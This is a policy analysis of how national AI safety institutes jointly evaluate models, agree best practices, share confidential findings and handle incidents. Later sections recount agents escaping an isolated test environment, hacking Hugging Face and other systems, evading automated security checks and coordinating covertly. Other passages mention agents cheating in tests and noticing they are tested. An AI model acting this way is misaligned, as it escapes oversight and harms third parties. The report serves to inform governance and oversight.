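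This division of work can affect the quality of the results. In the agent exercise, the automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India does not belong to the Network, and Kenya's staff were the best placed to notice when the grader misread Kiswahili, but Kenya had little control over it. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused the errors, but they recommend that every participant lead at least one part of an exercise and run models directly. Borrowing experts may be the quickest way for a small institute to do this. Australia drew on researchers from five outside organisations for the language exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

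Korea and Singapore have since tried a design that makes agreement between the institutes' results stronger evidence. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a test of whether agents could complete ordinary office work without leaking sensitive data. The test covered 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, and five kinds of leak (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026). The two institutes agreed on the scenarios and the main features of the agents, but each used its own test environment. A bug in one environment would therefore probably show up as a difference between the results, though a badly written scenario would still mislead both institutes.

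The whole Network could get much of this benefit with modest effort. One institute could run the full test on the shared platform, and another could repeat a random sample of it with code it wrote itself. If their results differed, they would know where to start looking for the cause. Somebody would still have to read a sample of the records, because both institutes would use the same questions and repeating the test would not reveal faulty ones.

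### Why the institutes tested public models

Almost all the models in these exercises were open-weight, so anyone could already download them. Governments worry most about the strongest models, which would ideally be tested before release, when a warning could still change what the developer does. A critic could fairly say that the institutes avoided the models that mattered most.

The institutes had good practical reasons to choose an open-weight model. Every member can run the same copy, change its settings and show the others every answer. With an unreleased model, the developer's agreement with one institute may not allow that institute to share access or results with the other nine. An exercise on such a model might have excluded Kenya and Canada. The choice of model also matters less in a study of testing methods than in a safety assessment, because a misnamed file or a badly chosen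 token limit can distort any model's score.

Other findings depend more on the model. Doubling the token limit barely helped Models E and F, but Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could make a more capable agent look weaker than it is. The finding that prompts had no significant effect may also not hold for other models. Both models failed around nine in ten Cybench attempts, and a better prompt cannot help much with a challenge that is far beyond the model. Prompts might matter more for a stronger model, for which many challenges are just within reach.

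Stronger models may also be more likely to notice they are being tested. In the fraud tasks, even these older agents sometimes recognised the simulation. One invented personal details for a false identity, used them to apply for an American social security number, and then said that people should use such simulations responsibly. The reviewers counted at least two cases of this awareness in English for Model A and five for Model B. If an agent behaves differently because it thinks the task is simulated, several institutes could measure the same behaviour correctly and still be wrong about what the agent would do for a customer.

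The exercises on public models have therefore produced a good list of things to check, but not a set of settings that an institute can copy for the next frontier model. The testers recommended trying a few representative tasks on each new model before the full evaluation. Institutes with access to the same unreleased model could do this together in private and, if the developer agreed, publish only the lessons about method. None of the Network's three published exercises worked this way.

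## Agreed guidance on how to evaluate AI models

A best practice document gives advice that the members of a body have agreed to publish together but that nobody has to follow. For example, it might advise evaluators to compare an automatic grader's marks with human marks before relying on the grader. A shared finding describes what happened and leaves evaluators to decide what to do about it. In the joint exercises, for instance, the institutes found that automatic graders often disagree with human ones.

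A technical standard is more exact than guidance. It might specify how many answers people must check and how often an automated grader has to agree with them. In 2025 NIST published an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, an early text that should eventually fit with international standards on the subject.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026).

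In practice the categories overlap. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models describe it as voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, evaluations must be reproducible and have internal validity (the result comes from the model, not a fault in the test) and external validity (the result also holds outside the test). The terms that evaluators agree among themselves can therefore affect whether a company is found to have met its legal duties.

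### How the members reached agreement

US CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Researchers and company staff joined the workshops. On 13 February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus, which UK AISI set out:

- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
- They should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work.
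- They should test either the model's best performance or its performance in expected use, depending on the purpose.
- They should check the quality of their results even when resources are short, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should describe each evaluation separately in a report.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Evaluators should strengthen the validity of their results with estimates of uncertainty and realistic test conditions.
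- They should consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

The members and the companies left five questions open:

- Should evaluations start from a theory of harm (a risk model)?
- What should evaluators do first when money, people and time are limited?
- Which information should they share, and which should they withhold?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should evaluators test whole AI systems, and not only the models inside them?

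Most of the agreed points would apply equally well to research in other fields. The open questions are harder because any answer would have drawbacks for someone. For instance, a strict report template would make it easier to compare two institutes' results, but an institute with an unusual test might have to leave out the most useful part of its results.

The members completed their first guidance document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, when they met in Seoul in July 2026. It turns several of the February points into detailed steps, particularly those on objectives, quality checks and validity. It has no advice on explaining results to non-specialists or on testing in different languages, although the members had devoted a joint exercise to language testing. Individual institutes addressed some of the open questions in their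 own notes.

### Choosing what to measure

The Network wrote the document for third-party evaluators who run existing benchmarks and grade the answers with software, especially those new to evaluation. It advises them to first write down why they are testing. For example, a company that wants AI to screen job applicants may care most about not missing strong candidates or about keeping out weak ones, and these aims require different scoring methods.

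Evaluators should then define exactly which ability they want to measure. A test has construct validity if it measures that ability. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network, and picks a multiple-choice quiz on computer security. A model that has learned the textbook material might score 95% and still be unable to break into a network, because the quiz measures knowledge about security rather than skill in attacking. The quiz could still serve as a quick first check if the evaluator showed that models with higher scores also did better in simulated break-ins.

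Automatic grading makes this mistake more tempting, because software can mark a quiz far more easily than a break-in. The Network therefore wants evaluators to justify any use of automation and to check automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

A benchmark must also have the right difficulty. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when all the best models score close to 100%, because it no longer separates them. Scores from human experts help readers interpret low numbers, since 10% is a strong result on a test where experts score 5%. The Network also recommends reading some of the questions, which could have helped it find the faulty tasks in its own agent exercise.

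The last danger at this stage is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes material from the test. Suppose a model can normally solve 60% of the questions in a 200-question benchmark, but its training data included the answers to 50 of them. It gets those 50 right and solves 90 of the other 150, for a score of 70%. A better model that scores 65% without having been trained on any of the answers would rank below it.

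Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping questions or answers private. Scale AI, a company that works with the US centre on testing, did so with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, hosted by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian institute suggests publishing only part of a benchmark and using the rest as a control. The model in the example would score 70% on the public questions and about 60% on the secret ones, so evaluators could detect the problem from the gap. However, outsiders cannot check secret questions for mistakes.

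### Designing the test and getting the most out of a model

Before running any tests, evaluators should write a protocol that fixes the questions, prompts, settings and scoring method. The protocol is partly meant to make scores comparable, so that a difference between two scores reflects a difference between the models. The Network therefore wants evaluators to grade uniformly but use prompts that suit the purpose of the test.

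For example, testers might compare how well two models summarise medical notes. When both receive the same short request, Model X scores 60 and Model Y scores 70. When testers write the best prompt they can find for each model, X scores 85 and Y scores 75. A hospital whose doctors will type short requests should prefer Y, while a government that wants to know the most a model can do should look at X's score of 85. Both comparisons would be invalid if the grader had penalised missing doses in only one model's summaries.

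Finding the best prompt is part of capability elicitation, and it can easily inflate a score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the prompt. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts and reports the best result will, on average, report about 59%, with the extra nine points due to luck.

According to the Network, adjusting a test on the same questions that produce the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. To prevent this, the Network tells evaluators to divide the questions into three separate sets. They use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% to adjust prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

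The rule works well for large benchmarks but makes scores on small ones much less precise. With a benchmark of 100 questions, the final score would be based on about 25, and the margin of error for a model with a true score of 50% would be about 20 percentage points either way, twice as much as with all 100. Cybench, the hacking test from the joint exercises, has only 40 challenges, which would leave 8 to 12 for the final score. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that evaluators with a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for adjustments. Evaluators with a very small one have to choose between a score that may be inflated and one that is very uncertain.

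Evaluators should also record the settings they used, including how much reasoning the model was allowed to do and whether its safeguards were on. The company that hosts the model matters too, because hosts can serve the same model with different limits or in a compressed form. Even at a temperature of zero, which should remove randomness, answers can vary because of how the host batches requests.

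### Running the test and looking for faults

Evaluators should begin with small runs and spend heavily only once these work. They should label each version of their code and log the model version, the settings, and everything the model and the automatic grader wrote. Such records let the institutes explain Singapore's low score in the pilot.

The Network treats debugging as work that continues throughout the test. Its members want evaluators to read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, and to look for several problems:

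- The model may have cheated, for example by searching for the answers online, finding a solution file or switching off a check that it was failing.
- It may have refused a task or misunderstood the instructions.
- It may have behaved differently because it noticed that it was in a test. A model that does not mention this may still have noticed, and nobody yet has a good way to measure how often that happens.
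- The host may have served a faulty or weakened version of the model.

When there are too many transcripts for people to read, evaluators can use another AI model to scan them, provided they check a sample of its findings by hand.

To detect a weakened model, the Network suggests comparing results on the small exploratory set with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. Two to five questions can expose a badly broken model, but not one that has lost ten percentage points. The method also risks bias, because an evaluator who looks for faults only when its score differs from the developer's will tend to correct its results towards the figure that independent testing is supposed to check.

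### The debt to an American draft

Much of this advice comes from NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks that US CAISI based on its experience testing models with American developers. CAISI published the draft on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network's consensus, and invited comments until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is voluntary, and its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results.

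The Network's document follows the order of the draft's first two parts and has no equivalent of the third. It takes its three principles for designing a protocol (comparability, external validity and cost control) from the draft, and refers readers to it for more detail at almost every step. NIST had announced in February that the consensus reflected many of US CAISI's own efforts.

The draft is broader because it also covers agents. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that one of the draft's protocols limits an agent to 500,000 weighted tokens of input and output, so that a system cannot beat its rivals just by using more computing power. Besides shortening an American text, the Network takes its advice on dividing the questions from the British institute, and in several places it uses a Singaporean guide to testing applications.

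This arrangement is practical because a company that follows the American guide will need few changes to follow the international one. It also gives the United States a good deal of influence, since an evaluator in Kenya who wants the details has to consult a text that the US government can revise without asking Kenya.

Weaknesses in the draft can spread in the same way. In comments to NIST, researchers at Princeton argued that reliability should be an objective in its own right, alongside accuracy. For example, two models might each complete 80% of a company's tasks, but one that always fails at the same kind of task is much more useful than one that fails at random, because staff can do those tasks themselves instead of checking everything. The Network's document also concentrates on capability and mentions reliability only in passing.

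### Small budgets and whole systems

The Network acknowledges that many third-party evaluators lack the resources to do everything it recommends, but does not say what they should do first. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the French institute's note advises evaluators to start with the decision their work will inform, ask who will make it, and work out which results would change what happens next. They should then run light tests for signs of a problem, investigate further if they find any, and report the limits of what they did.

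Belmar, the invented country with nine technical staff, could use this method well. Its telecoms regulator can suspend a model, so the laboratory would first ask which results would lead to a suspension, and could postpone any test that had no bearing on that decision. This could save a lot of money. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing several agents on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, cost tens of thousands of dollars.

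A light test can also miss a real danger. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a harmful task, there is about a 60% chance that ten attempts will all fail. Belmar would then see no sign of a problem and stop. The French approach is therefore less safe when a light test finds nothing. The European Commission concedes that how much testing is enough remains unsettled, even for companies with a legal duty to assess risks.

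Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) addresses how to test whole systems. A system is the finished product that people use, which combines a model with company data, filters and tools. The paper uses made-up facts to illustrate how systems differ from models. A model might invent a historical event, while a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay out the wrong refund or report a payment it never made.

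Testers should reproduce the product's real working conditions, including its tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations, without letting the test affect live systems. They should also examine how the system reached its result, because a refund agent that pays the right customer the right amount without checking the order has passed by luck. For a system with a fixed procedure, testers can check that it took each step in order. An agent with more freedom may find a different but equally good route, so it is better to check whether it reached certain milestones.

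The institute proposes two ways to set a pass mark. Some failures, such as leaking a customer's records, may be unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, and the company should fix them and test again. For other failures, testers can compare the system with its earlier version, similar products or people doing the same job.

The institute acknowledges that this realism makes results harder to compare. A test that closely imitates one bank's chatbot is very informative for that bank but reveals little about another bank's chatbot. Singapore's solution is to develop shared reporting standards for such tests, which would return the members to their unresolved argument about templates.

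### Agents and other omissions

The Network limited its document to automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It left out:

- safeguard tests, in which testers try to trick a model into breaking its rules
- evaluations of agents
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with a model and without it, for example with only an internet search
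- the interpretation of results

The document also doesn't explain how to build a new evaluation. Because of these omissions, an evaluator could follow the whole document and still only partly answer many of the questions that worry governments most, such as whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, whether criminals could get round its safeguards, or whether it might act against its instructions.

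Starting with automated tests was reasonable, because they are cheap, new evaluators are likely to run them first, and the members had already practised them together. But leaving out agents is a serious omission, because models now do much of their work as agents. Evaluators have to check an agent's every step, and they cannot easily tell whether the model, the tools or the surrounding software caused a change in its performance, as Chen and colleagues explain. Agents also produce so many records that evaluators use other agents to read them, and those agents can make mistakes.

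Some of the Network's advice still applies to agents. Evaluators still need a clear objective, complete logs and separate questions for the final score, and the warnings about cheating are more relevant to agents than to chatbots. The Network refers readers to the American draft and to outside researchers for how to design the software around an agent or the isolated environment in which it runs.

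The AI Security Institute gave no date for the guidance on agents that the members planned after the Seoul meeting. The first document came seven months after the San Diego workshops, and at the same pace the guidance on agents would appear in early 2027. Guidance on groups of agents working together may take longer. IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) reports that the UN Panel found no solid frameworks for evaluating such groups.

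American officials have meanwhile continued to publish drafts on subjects that the Network left out. In August 2026 NIST released a framework for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, including evaluations of agents (ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). On 24 November the US centre asked for comments on a draft about evaluating uplift driven by super intelligence (SI), according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). If the Network takes up these subjects, its members may again start from an American text.

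### Does consensus produce only the obvious?

Requiring all ten governments to agree may limit the guidance to points that nobody disputes. Several of the February points are uncontroversial, such as that evaluations should have a purpose and that officials should be able to understand the reports. Where participants disagreed, such as on risk models and templates, they published questions without answering them.

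Agreed guidance is useful even when it is uncontroversial, because people often neglect advice they accept. For example, the Network finds that evaluators commonly adjust a test on the same questions that produce the final score, which no expert would defend. A new evaluator can also use the document as a checklist, and a client can ask whether the evaluator followed it.

Institutes need common definitions before they can compare results. Suppose a model solves a task in one of five attempts. An institute that averages the attempts reports 20%, one that counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds reports 100%, and one that goes by the majority of attempts reports 0%. All three have described the same behaviour correctly, but a reader who sees only the percentages will think they disagree about the model.

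Basic vocabulary also varies. The Network's term "capability elicitation" appears as "performance optimisation" in the American draft. Some evaluators use "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and others for a whole round of testing, so a report that a model failed an evaluation could mean either. The Network's document ends with a glossary, which is probably the part members found easiest to agree on and is still one of the most useful. NIST describes shared concepts and terms as essential for different evaluation methods to work together. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar lesson from nanotechnology, telecommunications and other fields, and recommends settling definitions and measurements early.

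Shared definitions make differences between evaluations easier to see, but they don't remove them. The Network sets no minimum number of attempts and no rate at which an automatic grader must agree with people, so two evaluators could follow all its advice and still report different scores. If both publish their settings, a reader can at least find out why. To share a threshold for cyber-attacks, Arden and Belmar would still have to agree on how to count successes and attempts.

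The Singaporean and French notes contain proposals that go beyond what all ten members accept. If other institutes test them and publish the results, the Network will have evidence to use when it returns to the open questions.

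## Confidential findings, incident reports and access to models

One question that the Network left open in February 2026 was which information evaluators should share and which they should withhold. It matters most to institutes that test unreleased models, because they hold four kinds of material that they cannot freely pass on:

- Trade secrets belong to the developer. An institute may learn how a company's safeguards work, usually under an agreement that limits who else can find out.
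- Test questions lose their value once they are public, because developers may train their next models on them.
- Some findings would help an attacker, such as a prompt that reliably gets a model past its safeguards.
- Classified material comes from other parts of government, and only people with security clearance may read it. An intelligence agency might tell an institute which weapons a terrorist group is trying to make.

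An institute might use an agency's secret knowledge to write questions about a weapon, put them to an unreleased model, and find a prompt that gets the model to answer. Its report can then contain the secret knowledge, the questions, details of the model and the prompt.

### What can go to whom

In its July 2026 note, published by ISED, the Canadian institute says evaluators should be open by default. They should always explain why and how they ran a test, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and whether they have a conflict of interest. They should withhold dangerous datasets, methods of breaking safeguards, and a large share of their test questions. They can still describe how they made and checked a secret dataset, and perhaps publish some invented examples.

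How much to withhold depends on the reader. The Canadian institute divides readers into the public, trusted bodies such as other governments, and the developer, who may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. It counts the Network's members as trusted, and suggests that evaluators could use a secure route to send them methods of breaking safeguards.

The note does not deal with trade secrets or classified material. These are harder to share, because the developer or agency that supplied them decides where they may go. Adding both, along with a smaller circle of close allies, gives a division like this:

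| Material | The public | All ten institutes | Close allies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Whatever the developer agrees to publish | Whatever the developer lets the institute pass on | The same, though a developer may agree to more |
| Test questions | A sample, and an account of how the institute wrote them | Most of the rest | Questions that contain dangerous or secret knowledge |
| Help for attackers | The general type of weakness | The method, by a secure route | Methods that nobody can yet defend against |
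| Classified material | Usually nothing | A summary without the secret parts | The full report, for staff with clearance |

The third column has a complication, because a company may not want its secrets to reach the EU AI Office, which can fine it.

Material can also move from one category to another. Thurnherr recommends that governments keep monitoring the factors behind a decision to share, because those factors change. For instance, an institute may be able to publish the method once a developer has repaired a weakness.

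### Britain, Canada and the Five Eyes

In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security. According to the text reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, they promised to work on common security standards, hold regular exchanges on new risks and testing methods, and look into exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations. They will also share more information, partly through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets for decades.

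The two governments' first agreement, in 2024, was mainly about research. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* listed shared expertise, secondments and computing power. The new text does not define "sensitive reporting", but the phrase presumably covers findings that neither government would send to the whole Network.

They probably chose this route because intelligence agencies already have secure networks, staff with clearance, and rules on what a recipient may do with a report. The five countries' cyber security agencies also share information on threats. In June 2026 they jointly urged business leaders to prepare for attacks that use AI, in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*. The Network has no secretariat and would have to build such a system from nothing.

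Institutes share less sensitive material through other channels. The British technology ministry, DSIT (2026), says the British institute shares best practice through the Network and agreements with individual countries. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says a memorandum between Australia and Canada covers exchanges on risks, tools and evaluations.

Only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes. The EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore do not.

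### Incidents and early warnings

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does, whether through misuse, a malfunction or its own unexpected behaviour. An early warning is a message that an incident may happen or spread, received while there is still time to act. A benchmark score can wait a month while lawyers decide who may see it, but a warning would be useless by then, so governments need to decide in advance who receives warnings.

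Other fields already have systems for sharing warnings and incident reports. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites international health rules, which require governments to report certain signals within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about what a report means during a crisis. In the United States, each critical sector has a lead agency that keeps permanent channels open to the companies in that sector.

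Mengesha argues that AI incidents are harder to classify because they cross the boundaries between fields and it is often unclear how dangerous they are. A model that copied itself out of a laboratory and then got no further would be worrying, but it might not have harmed anyone.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes. Some US states have set their own reporting deadlines, and the Paris Call includes a warning mechanism.

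### The breach of Hugging Face

In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well its most capable models could hack. It disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability, and ran the models as agents in an environment that it intended to isolate from the internet. The agents got out and, while trying to solve the test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu (2026) in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

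In July Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, reported how long OpenAI had taken to notice the hack. In August OpenAI published a technical report that revealed earlier warning signs. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) and *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) summarised the report. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found more traces from May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

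| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and seem to have probed its network | Apparently nobody | The Straits Times |
| 26 May | By this date, agents had reached the internet from the test environment | A team inside OpenAI | Metz and Stone |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff decided not to stop the test | OpenAI's on-call staff | Sabin |
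| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which later called the FBI | Satter and colleagues |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had hacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was | Satter and colleagues |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI found signs of the escape in its records | OpenAI | Satter and colleagues |
| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face | Both companies | Avcioglu |
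| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible | The public | Avcioglu |

Satter and colleagues relied on unnamed sources, and an OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" without describing them. But the company's own report gave much the same dates for the intrusion and its discovery. OpenAI also acknowledged in the report that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

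OpenAI therefore had one warning more than six weeks before the break-in and a second warning two weeks before it. Its staff had enough information, but four people told Reuters that the company often ran several tests at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. The agents also made detection harder. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that assessed the breach independently, concluded that the agents had tried to avoid automated security checks at both companies, though they seemed to make less effort to hide from people.

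The victim told the FBI about the attack before OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face. The European Commission learned of OpenAI's role before the public did, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic also gave the Commission advance notice that its models had hacked three companies during tests. CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had received a briefing by 23 July. None of these accounts mentions a warning through the Network.

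### What the UN Panel added

On 21 September the UN Panel published its first thematic brief, on the breach. The Panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio explained in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that researchers had long named three conditions for it: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three were now present together in a real system.

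The brief also said that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a software tool not designed for that purpose, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group.

The Panel offered two explanations. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cyber security. The more troubling one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The difference matters to other governments because OpenAI could fix poor security by itself, but if training was also to blame, any developer that trains agents in a similar way might have the same problem, and every institute should be warned.

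Good evidence supports the second explanation. Sabin reports that OpenAI found cases in which its training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles by unintended methods. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. By September OpenAI had stopped describing the breach mainly as a security issue. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it blamed models that resorted to "misaligned strategies" on hard tasks.

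The Panel had to work from evidence that others supplied or published. Its brief came two months after the public announcement, too late to warn anyone about this breach. The brief was valuable because experts from every region gave the same account to all governments, including those outside the Network. The Panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. It also suggested that governments could adapt incident reporting and independent scrutiny from aviation and medicine.

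### Would a shared channel have helped?

If OpenAI had promised to tell a national institute within three days whenever an agent left its test environment without permission, a report would have arrived by the end of May. The institute could have asked which outside systems the agents had touched, and OpenAI might then have found the activity of 13 May. The institute could also have sent other institutes a short warning, without naming the company or the method, so that they could ask other developers to check their own tests.

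A channel might also have helped Hugging Face, which knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not who had built the agent. If Hugging Face had been able to ask every frontier developer in confidence as soon as it suspected an AI agent, it might have found the owner before 19 July.

Even with all of this, the breach might still have happened. OpenAI's on-call staff looked at the alarm in June and decided that the test could continue, and an institute with less information might well have agreed. A company also cannot report an incident it does not know about. OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a registry of software packages, in May, and two people told Reuters that employees realised this only after outside researchers had found it.

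Even when a company knows about an incident, it may not think it has to report it. OpenAI notified the EU AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, but Euractiv found that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems or on a German-language website that its agents had used as a message board. OpenAI has not confirmed the researchers' claim that its agents tried to exploit security flaws at RubyGems. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that EU law covered the Hugging Face breach but may not cover future incidents. The reporting threshold should be much lower for early warning, since the events of May looked minor at the time.

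Without an agreed contact, incident reports can be slow to reach the right people, as happened in Australia. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got round the blocks on a government website with health care statistics. OpenAI discovered this in August and emailed the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency took another five days to tell the country's cyber security centre. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

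Australia belongs to both the Five Eyes and the Network and has its own institute, but none of that helped, because these arrangements connect governments with one another and the news came from a company. A named official at the institute who could be reached by telephone at night would have been an inexpensive improvement.

By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations about similar activity. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, some were government bodies, and press reports named the US Commerce Department, the parent of US CAISI. OpenAI generally withholds the names of those affected, which is reasonable because publicity might invite more attacks, but this lets a single company decide who learns what. A shared channel could give the institutes the complete list in confidence, so they could look for patterns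 that no single victim would notice.

The AI Office did not have to rely on voluntary disclosure. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

### The American order of June 2026

An institute that cannot run a model has no findings of its own to share or keep secret. It must wait for a warning from the developer or another institute. In April 2026 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

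Two months later, President Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, citing national security. The National reported that on 12 June the company went further and disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Anthropic may have had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

At the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June, President Macron led talks with leaders and technology executives on giving "trusted partners" access to the strongest models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The partners could have been countries or companies. Supporters argued that G7 members would use the models to build defences against cyber-attacks. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen appealed to the "mutual interest" of American and European companies.

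The American limits on Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have been short-lived. By 23 July natoaktual.cz, citing the Washington Post, was describing them as temporary. It is unclear exactly when they ended or on what conditions, and no agreement on trusted partners appears to be public.

It is also unclear whether foreign institutes lost access along with everyone else while the order was in force, or kept it under separate agreements. Neither the British institute nor Anthropic seems to have explained which happened. The British institute's access to new American models was in doubt again in September and resumed in October.

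The Commission, by contrast, was still negotiating with Anthropic in late July over how to test Mythos, although the company had already let the EU's cyber security agency analyse the model, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The Commission wanted to ensure that the tests would not endanger essential infrastructure or reveal sensitive information to the company. Protecting the testers' own confidential information can delay access even when a developer is willing to grant it.

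Nobody has yet found out what an American developer would do if the AI Office used its legal power to demand a model and the White House forbade the company to hand it over.

### Two classes of member

One objection to closed channels is that they divide the Network into two classes. Six members would help write guidance and grade answers, while the other four exchanged the most important findings. Members outside these channels, such as Kenya or Japan, could not judge whether the guidance dealt with the real dangers, and might hear about a threat only after an attack. After the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made a broader argument for openness, saying that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety (Geo News, *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw*, 2026).

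The objection is right about the inequality, but its remedy is less convincing. If the British government could not restrict a classified report to its close allies, it would probably keep the report to itself rather than send it to all ten members. A closed channel at least lets someone else check the finding. Membership of the inner group is also less useful than it appears, as Australia learned from its 84-day wait and Britain from its uncertain access to American models.

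The greater danger is that officials will send too much through the closed channel. They may lose their jobs for sharing a secret too widely, but they will rarely face consequences for withholding a harmless finding. Over time, even routine results could go only to the Five Eyes. Members could guard against this by writing a second version of every closed report for all ten institutes, and by publishing how many closed reports they send each year. They could also open the closed channel to any member that protects secrets well enough, regardless of its alliances. Mengesha proposes a similar division for a registry of crisis plans, with a widely available library of scenarios and restricted access to each organisation's detailed response.

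Arden and Belmar, the two invented countries, show how a second version could work. Arden's institute finds that an unreleased model, given a certain prompt, breaks into a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. It sends the prompt and the full records to the developer and one close ally. With the developer's consent, it also tells every other institute the score, the expected release date and the kind of network at risk. Belmar never sees the prompt, but its regulator, which can take up to 30 days to suspend a model, can start preparing before the release.

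## How recommendations reach frontier developers

The institutes and the Network can only advise most frontier developers. Their advice reaches developers through five routes: testing agreements, company pledges, laws and codes, technical standards and tools, and third-party evaluators. Advice can become an obligation through any of these routes, but the Network cannot make it one.

| Route | How advice reaches the company | Step at which it can become an obligation |
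|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | An institute tells the developer what it found | The developer accepts a contract term, or a law makes the test compulsory |
| Company pledges | The company publicly promises to follow a practice | A law requires the company to do what it has promised |
| Laws and codes | Drafters take a practice from existing guidance | The law takes effect, or a regulator treats the practice as part of compliance |
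| Standards and tools | Engineers adopt a standard or install software | A law, regulator or customer's contract requires the standard |
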